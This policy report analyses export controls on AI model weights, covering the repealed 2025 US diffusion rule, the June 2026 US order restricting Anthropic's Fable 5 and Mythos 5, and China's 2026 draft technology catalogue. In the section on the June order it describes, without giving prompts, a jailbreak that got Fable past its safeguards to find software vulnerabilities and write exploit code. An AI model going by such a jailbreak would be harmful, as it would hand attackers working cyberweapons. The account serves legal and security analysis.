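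The calculation would have been difficult because it required choosing benchmarks, identifying the best published model, and estimating how much compute a hypothetical developer using the best published methods would need to match it. BIS named no benchmarks. It referred to an "aggregate" of widely used ones in the Note and to an "average" in the section on classification requests, and these could give different rankings. The threshold in theory moved on the day somebody published a better model, but most exporters would probably have waited for an official figure.

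Published models and their derivatives raised fewer such questions, because a company could check for itself whether weights were on a public website and knew how much training it had added. It needed the Note 2 figure only if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

### Companies based in allied countries

License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) was the only general authorisation for controlled weights. Unlike Notes 1 and 2, it left the model subject to export controls and set conditions for the recipient. License Exception LPP, which BIS created for small quantities of chips, did not cover weights.

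The recipient and its ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to put advanced models to good economic use. Many EU members were not on the list, including Austria, Poland and Portugal.

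The exception depended on where a company had its headquarters, and an eligible company could hold the weights almost anywhere. An American developer could place them in its own data centre in India, and a French bank could receive them at its branch in Brazil. An Indian company could not receive them under the exception, even at an office in London. Nobody could use the exception to send weights to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

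The storage site also had to meet security standards that BIS had written for large data centres. Among other things:

- The operator had to follow the federal government's security controls for highly sensitive cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- It had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data.
- It had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If somebody could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed API.
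- It had to vet everyone with unescorted access and bar people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

Companies had until January 2026 to meet these standards. Buyers of chips under the same exception also had to sign a certificate about how they would use the chips, but recipients of weights did not.

BIS also exempted some deemed exports. It required no licence to give access to the weights to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the 19 destinations. For example, an AI developer in California could let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights, although it could not send them to an Indian company.

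### Access through an API

BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. It wanted to control where the weights were while still letting customers everywhere use the models. It also pointed out that developers of closed models usually build in safeguards against dangerous requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and that someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily.

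Approved data centres abroad could offer API access as well. BIS wrote that it would forbid this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

Under the rule, a company in Poland could therefore easily download any open-weight model or send requests to a closed American one, but it could hardly ever get the closed model's weights. This would have been a disadvantage for customers such as hospitals or banks that cannot send their data to an outside server, and it gave them a reason to prefer open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

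### Support and opposition

The public argument was mostly about chips and the ranking of countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the rule. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes considerable opposition from American allies and AI companies, who argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and slow innovation. According to Mondaq, several prominent technology companies complained that it hindered American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies supported it.

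In May 2025 the new administration sided with the critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) objected that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS did not direct any of these objections at the exemptions for open-weight and weaker models. The complaint about second-tier status applies to License Exception AIA, though, because it divided countries more sharply than the chip rules did. The complaint about burdens is weaker for model weights, because the control covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations and BIS had exempted many of the likely recipients.

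### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department promised a replacement but withdrew the draft from White House review in March 2026.

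In the meantime, ECCN 4E091 and its Notes remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The department argued that it had only begun a process and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. GAO disagreed in a decision on 12 May 2026. It found that by refusing to enforce the rule against anyone, the department had suspended duties that were still legally in effect, rather than just setting priorities among cases, and therefore had to submit the announcement to Congress. GAO declined to review the planned rescission because the department had not yet taken the steps to carry it out.

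BIS still did not enforce the rule after the decision. The law firm Pillsbury noted afterwards that BIS had not submitted the announcement and had not said whether it would. For a year and a half after the announcement, the rule formally required companies to have a licence to export controlled weights, but they faced no prospect of enforcement.

BIS ended this situation with its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. In that rule, BIS stated that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster explain that BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for chips and added new ones. It put nothing in place of ECCN 4E091. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main new control applies to chips and related items in data centres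 that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change it.

Now that ECCN 4E091 has been removed, Notes 1 and 2 have no legal effect, and License Exception AIA has no controlled weights to authorise. BIS can still require a licence by letter, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. The entry was still on the list then, but it would have been of little use because it did not restrict API access, and the department wanted to stop foreigners from using the models at all.

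## What happened when the US controlled two models without an exemption?

The Commerce Department's control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days in June 2026. For the first 14 days it had no exemptions, even for allied governments or Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Anthropic switched both models off everywhere. The department then exempted a list of American organisations from the control on one of the models, and four days later it lifted the control on both.

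### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to federal officials, including the Treasury Secretary.

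On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His letter required the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

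"Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign persons because, as the R Street Institute notes, people sign up for a cloud service with details such as an email address and an IP address. An IP address may show roughly where somebody is, but it would not distinguish a French student in Boston from an American one.

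### Release in two steps

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

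The letter did not lift the controls on Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who the users were, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June the department lifted the control on both models in a third letter (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

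Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks over 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for testing and research.

### Was Anthropic exporting anything?

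Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mondaq. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR gives the power to send is-informed letters about military-intelligence risks, and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a hospital in Norway. According to Mondaq, the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but there is no known precedent for applying such a finding to every foreigner. Section 4817 requires interagency review and public notice. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had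 completed these steps.

Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers, which was the harder problem for the department. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the department wrote to Anthropic.

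To treat use by foreigners inside the United States as a deemed export, the department also needed to show a "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review cites BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

Commerce has three possible replies:

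- **Distillation.** A rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, so access gradually gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay doubts that this is enough. The EAR do not treat sharing object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.
- **Dangerous answers.** Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might therefore be a controlled export in itself. But this would justify a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.
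- **The purpose of the law.** Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the general case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for controlling weights, but it does not show that answering a prompt transfers them.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict API access. Lutnick had required a licence to "export" the models without stating that use through an API counted as an export. If Phillips-Robins is right, Anthropic could have kept both models running for customers and applied for licences only for foreign employees who handled the weights, though few companies would risk prosecution to test that reading.

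### The lawsuit and the bill

Nobody has tested it in court either, although Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claims the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable was integral to its platform, although the model had been out for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it.

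Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court never decided whether the department had the power it claimed.

Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). According to WilmerHale, BIS had pushed for the bill, which suggests the bureau doubted its existing authority.

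The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three other export bills to the annual defence package. All three concern chips or the equipment for making them.

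Even if the act became law, it would probably not affect open-weight models. It would extend BIS's power to cover remote access to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not subject to them. An American cloud company could then host an open-weight model for foreign customers without a licence, while the developer of a closed model might need one to offer the same service.

### No threshold and no general authorisation

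Under the January 2025 rule, a developer could compare its training compute with 10^26 operations and tell, at least roughly, whether its model was covered. The letter of 12 June named two products and gave no criteria, so other developers could not tell whether their models might also be restricted. The four House members asked what "principled distinctions" the department was drawing among advanced models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, already evaluated frontier models before release, but Hoefer notes that the government had not published which test results would lead to which restrictions.

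The government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit access to its new model, GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI restricted it to a small group of vetted partners. This left OpenAI's customers in much the same position as Anthropic's, but there was no export order that anyone could challenge.

The order also had no general authorisation and none of the 2025 rule's exemptions for API access or permanent staff. Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign engineers, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem. The exemption of 26 June helped them, but it covered only those named on a list. There was no published security standard that a bank in Canada, for example, could meet to be added.

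### Was the capability already available?

Unlike the 2025 rule, the June order included no comparison with models the public could already download. Anthropic argued from the first day that the order was pointless because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

It later published test results in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable, could reproduce the code exploiting one of these vulnerabilities. Security experts made a similar point in an open letter to Lutnick, and many added that they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

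The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports the same complaint. Officials may also have been concerned, as Semafor reports, about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer describes a separate, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

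Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its tests, but the results are specific enough for others to check, and they undermine the claim that Amazon's findings revealed a unique danger. Fable may still have been more capable than its rivals. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable is the same model with filters added. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually.

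An exemption for models no better than what the public can already get would have covered Fable only if the regulator judged it with its safeguards on. With the safeguards off, the regulator would have been judging Mythos, which would almost certainly not have qualified.

Hoefer relates this to a choice between two theories of control. A regulator can restrict only models that add to what an adversary could do anyway, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, however common. The second is easier to administer, because the first requires up-to-date knowledge of every competing model. Hoefer doubts that the responsible agencies have the technical capacity to make such comparisons. When an order states no criteria, companies have to guess which theory applies.

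### What a published control could have looked like

The department had a third option besides a letter and years of rulemaking. The Commerce Control List has a holding category, ECCN 0Y521, for items that no other entry covers but that BIS wants to control quickly. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. An entry can take effect on the day BIS publishes it, and it expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS used 0D521 in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

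Mondaq suggests using the category for AI models once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it. An entry might, for instance, cover any model that completes more than a given share of a specified set of hacking tasks with its safeguards off. BIS could add a note excluding models no better than the best published one, and a general authorisation for allied users whose provider monitors for misuse. Published weights would be exempt automatically under section 734.7.

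This would have let other developers know whether their own models were controlled and given allies a way to keep access. It would not have solved the legal problem with remote access, because adding a model to the control list does not make answering a prompt an export.

BIS has not published such an entry or any other general criteria for models since June. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release and directed agencies to create a formal process for assessing cyber capabilities, but neither sets an export threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that in November BIS removed the only list entry for model weights.

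The same November rule shows that BIS can write detailed criteria for remote access. It sets a numerical threshold for the computing power that data centres supply, and it exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. But it regulates chips and servers, so developers of closed models still have no comparable criteria to use in planning.

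### Allies and Chinese models

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked Donald Trump to exempt Britain, and Trump refused. French President Emmanuel Macron met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in Évian to discuss Europe's future access to their best models. European officials and other allies complained about depending on decisions made in Washington, according to Semafor. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the models became unavailable.

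They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup. An American order cannot switch off a copy that a hospital or ministry already runs on its own computers. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so foreign users have a reason to switch to Chinese models if Washington withdraws closed ones without warning.

There is little evidence that the June order caused such a move. Woodward and Rogoyski's argument is about dependence, and they do not measure what users did. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Fable had only just come out. Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5 remained available throughout, so most customers had a closer substitute than a Chinese model.

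A longer ban might have a larger effect now that open-weight models have improved. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model, though it trailed the best closed models. Isaac Harris, who runs the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was unclear how Washington would handle Chinese models in the American market that are equally dangerous but have weaker safeguards. Foreign users who switch to Chinese models can keep the weights they have downloaded, but they will depend on Beijing for the next version.

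## How does China's 2026 draft treat open-weight models?

China's draft, Announcement 48 of 16 October 2026, would exempt weights that are already public but require a licence for the first release of a large or advanced model. The Commerce Ministry has promised to make that licence automatic, though it has not yet explained the procedure. The draft also covers material that open-weight developers usually do not publish, such as training code.

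### The catalogue

The announcement would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Commerce Ministry has revised repeatedly since 2001. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 edition, describes the catalogue as one of three main documents listing what China controls. The other two cover dual-use items. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and technology trade regulations, not the dual-use regime. Officials therefore have wide grounds for adding a technology, which in the 2023 edition include national security, the public interest and public morals.

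In recent years the ministry has mostly used the catalogue for processing and manufacturing technologies, such as those for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing has also used the catalogue for software, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought it.

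Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibited technologies and 17 restricted ones among the 23 AI entries. The prohibited ones include tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical systems, large models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents meant for defence or core government systems. The restricted ones include AI for finding software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster.

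### The entry on large models

The entry that matters most for open-weight models restricts the "core technology" of large models. It covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), underlying source code and architecture design, as well as techniques for training models more efficiently and running the finished models faster. The American entry of January 2025 controlled only weights.

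This extra breadth affects companies that publish their weights, because most of them keep their training code and data-preparation software private. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, but under the draft it would still need a licence to send unpublished training code for the model to a partner in Singapore. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies to check for transfers like this even when they aren't delivering a complete model.

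A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- **Compute:** its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- **Size:** it has at least 2 trillion weights, or parameters.
- **Ranking:** it is in the world's top 10 in public evaluations at the time of export.

No Chinese model had met the compute test by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the size test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models above or near 1 trillion weights, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to meet the size test.

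The size test catches models that the compute test misses because of a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B gives both figures, 2.4 trillion weights in total and 95 billion active at a time. Only the active weights count towards the six operations per token, so the model would reach 10^26 operations after

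$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 9.5 \times 10^{10}} \approx 1.75 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or 175 trillion. A model of the same total size that used all its weights for every token would get there after about 7 trillion. Chinese developers are short of chips and favour the cheaper design, so a rule based on compute alone would have left all of them out for now.

Smaller models can fall below both the size and compute thresholds. In late November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported on an open-weight model from China Telecom with 285 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. The model is a seventh of the size that the draft would control, and it would have to be trained on close to 1,000 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold.

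A model with fewer than 2 trillion weights could still be covered because of its popularity. The ranking test refers to "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, without naming any, and the possible measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often customers call the model. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion weights in October, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first for usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks officials might well accept that ranking, since Xinhua and the *People's Daily* both cite OpenRouter as a measure of Chinese models' success abroad (Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). However, popularity and size may not be good measures of capability.

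The ranking test also has a timing problem. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking, so a developer that published the weights immediately would not meet the test at the moment of export. A developer that first offered the model through an API for a few weeks might meet it.

### Important data

Press accounts disagreed about how training on "important data" figured in the restriction. The Straits Times reported that the restriction applied to models that were trained on such data and also had 2 trillion parameters or a top-10 ranking. Shivam listed models trained on such data separately from those that meet the technical thresholds.

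Shivam's reading is correct. In their review of the annex to the announcement, Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate ground for control with its own exclusions. They add that meeting those exclusions does not exempt a model from the core-technology entry. Kimi K3 would therefore be restricted for its size whatever its training data, and a far smaller model could be restricted for its data alone.

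China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on important data is exempt from the restriction if the public can lawfully obtain that data. It is also exempt if four conditions hold: the data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material, the data has not substantially improved research capability in the core technologies of its field, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

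If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could include 20 billion from important data. A small model fine-tuned for one industry might easily fail the test, because most of its material may come from that industry's records. This test is the part of the draft most likely to affect weak open-weight models. Developers would have to know how regulators classify their data, because a model's size and performance would not determine whether it passes.

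The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on core data, with no such exclusions. Core data is a higher category covering information whose leak would be a "particularly serious threat".

### What the draft exempts

The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on what the developer does with it. The table shows how, assuming that the ministries adopt the draft unchanged and apply it as the Commerce Ministry explained in October.

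| What happens to the restricted model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Its weights are already public | Outside the control |
| The developer publishes its weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Foreigners use it through an API, website or app, on servers in China | Outside the control |
| Customers abroad run a "lightweight" version on their own devices | Outside the control |
| The developer runs it in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence if the risk is controllable |
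| The developer delivers the weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

The exclusion for public technology covers academic papers and open-source releases. According to Akin, it applies to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones.

The exemption for API access depends on where the weights are. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that calling something a "service" does not by itself exempt it, so a Chinese company that copied restricted weights to a server in Frankfurt would be exporting them even if its German customers used the model only through an API.

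The treatment of lightweight versions is harder to reconcile with that reasoning, because a model running on a laptop abroad has also left China. The ministry has not defined "lightweight". Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a compressed or distilled version may qualify where the full weights would not, and advise companies not to rely on calling a product an on-device model. Colville suggests the term might cover compressed models on laptops or even on ready-made office servers.

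Automatic licences would be available for restricted technologies but not for prohibited ones. Besides open-source releases and Chinese-run computing centres abroad, the spokesperson listed having chips manufactured abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards (谢 and 黄). Exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China promotes, would get further help. The spokesperson described the procedure as 即报即出, roughly "file and export".

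China has no established procedure of this kind for technology. The closest equivalent Colville found is for imports of goods, for which the Commerce Ministry has issued automatic licences since 2004, usually within ten working days. Two weeks would be a small delay for a model that took months to train, but it would matter more to developers who often release minor updates or need to publish a security fix.

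Ordinary licences involve more steps. According to National Law Review, the existing technology-trade regulations require an exporter to obtain a letter of intent before it starts substantive negotiations or signs anything. It must then obtain the licence itself. The draft would therefore make it easier to release weights publicly than to sell them to a single foreign buyer, such as a hospital in Norway.

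### "Already public" and "about to be published"

A first release "is not 'already public'", as National Law Review puts it, so the exclusion does not cover the act of publishing.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou finishes a model with 3 trillion weights. Under the draft, the weights are restricted technology while they sit on the company's own servers. Posting them on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, needs a licence because it moves the technology out of China, which is the ministry's test for an export. Once the weights are public, anyone may send them anywhere. Posting them only on a Chinese website would probably still need a licence, since the ministry treats open-sourcing itself as an export to be authorised. American law does not require an equivalent licence to publish weights.

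The gap is wider for prohibited technology because no automatic licence is available. A company could not lawfully publish a model trained on core data. If the weights became public anyway, the exclusion would apparently let everyone else pass them on, although the company might face penalties for the original release.

The draft may unintentionally restrict new research papers. The contents of a published paper are exempt because they are already public, but a new paper could describe an unpublished architecture or training method for a restricted model, which would be core technology. The spokesperson's list of situations for automatic licences includes open-source releases and joint research with foreign resources, but not academic publication. The list ends with "etc.", so officials could add it, and they have shown no wish to require licences for papers. American law expressly exempts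 research intended for publication.

### Registration since October

The licence requirements are still in draft, but since 16 October anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has had to register beforehand on the Commerce Ministry's website. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a duty.

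經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the four events that require registration:

- The owner transfers the technology to someone abroad.
- The owner licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign person or company, as would have happened in Meta's abandoned purchase of the agent company Manus.
- The ministry specifies some other situation.

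Publishing weights is not on the list by name, but it probably counts as licensing for use abroad, because an open-weight licence grants permission to everyone, including foreigners. The registration form supports this reading because it has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk takes to mean open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. However, the form also has fields for the recipient, destination and expected price, none of which an open release has.

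Exporters file a registration and do not have to wait for approval. They decide for themselves whether they have to register. Registration does not make the proposed bans binding early, so a company could for now register and export a technology that the final catalogue will prohibit, unless another law forbids it. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing is collecting data so that it can decide later what to license.

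### How developers responded

The October draft was milder than Chinese companies had reason to expect. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including some open-weight ones and some not yet released. According to 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, which summarised the report, participants also discussed making the leak or theft of core AI technology an offence under national security law. The draft did not restrict API access and offered open-source releases the quick route. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, which may explain the difference, although no company has described what it asked for.

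Open releases continued after the announcement. Four days later, on 20 October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps AI models run faster and more cheaply. DeepInfer is not a model, but Colville argues that it might need a licence under the draft because it is a technique for running models faster and supports the top-ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad (IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*).

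This is the best evidence that companies treat an open release as something to register. But it comes from state media's account of a new state policy, which does not specify what each company released or how long each waited. If DeepSeek's registration was for DeepInfer, the process took at most four days, including a weekend.

Moonshot then released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the duty still applied. If the new model is about as large as Kimi K3, it met the size test and Moonshot should have registered. It is unclear whether Moonshot did so. Either way, the interim regime did not stop China's leading open-weight developer from publishing its best model within three weeks of the announcement.

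The timing may have encouraged releases, because models made public before the final catalogue takes effect will be exempt. ChinaTalk sees this as an incentive for companies to rush to release models that exceed the thresholds. Keeping later models below them will be harder. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, but other developers could design theirs to fall just under 2 trillion.

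Some also fear that Chinese developers will end up with two versions of each model, a strong one for customers at home and a weaker one for foreigners. The July talks gave grounds for this fear, and the draft would make such a split possible if officials began to delay or refuse licences. The split would be hard to combine with open weights, because a file that anyone in China can download will reach other countries within hours. The developer would have to restrict access to the stronger version at home too, so it would no longer be an open-weight model. Under a strict regime, developers would more likely close their best models and release open weights for the next tier down. Nothing released since October shows this happening yet.

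National Law Review suggests that foreign companies seeking future Chinese models may find that contracts for hosted access are easier to fulfill than those that depend on delivery of weights. It also advises customers to plan for losing access. Shivam writes that Indian businesses using DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models face uncertainty about later releases.

Law firms mainly complain that the draft is vague. In Akin's view, the list of technologies and the activities that need registration are both unsettled. National Law Review notes that the ministry has yet to define who qualifies for an automatic licence and how to get one. It also treats the meaning of "actual controller" as an open question for companies with variable interest entities, a structure in which a foreign-registered parent controls a Chinese business through contracts instead of shares. The ministry's spokesperson, by contrast,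 called the scope precise and limited, with technical indicators for most entries. That description is fair for the criteria based on compute and size, but much less so for those based on rankings.

The consultation closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had neither adopted the revised catalogue nor given a date for doing so. The thresholds and automatic licences remain proposals, and registration is still compulsory.

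### Security, intellectual property or bargaining

The Commerce Ministry justifies the draft mainly on security grounds. Its spokesperson warned that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and said the rules would keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. These concerns explain the bans on malicious-code tools and on models trained on core data, but not the entry on large models. Under that entry, the ministry would automatically license open releases but more closely review a private copy for, say, a Norwegian hospital, even though someone planning a cyberattack would gain most from weights they can download anonymously and modify.

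Protecting intellectual property fits that entry better. ChinaTalk puts the controls on frontier models, chip design and clusters in this category, and notes that Xi Jinping has described intellectual property protection as a matter of national security. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, complains that American investment rules have led some US funds to demand that Chinese companies leave China altogether. It gives the example of an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States. The registration duty is aimed at such cases, since it covers sales of technology and changes of control.

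Open weights also don't fit this reading neatly, because publishing a model gives away much of the intellectual property in it. But ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies users, trust and recognition abroad, though it loses them some revenue. A government that wanted to keep those benefits and stop whole companies from leaving might write rules much like these, with free use of published weights, quick licences for new ones, and slower review when a single foreign buyer wants the technology.

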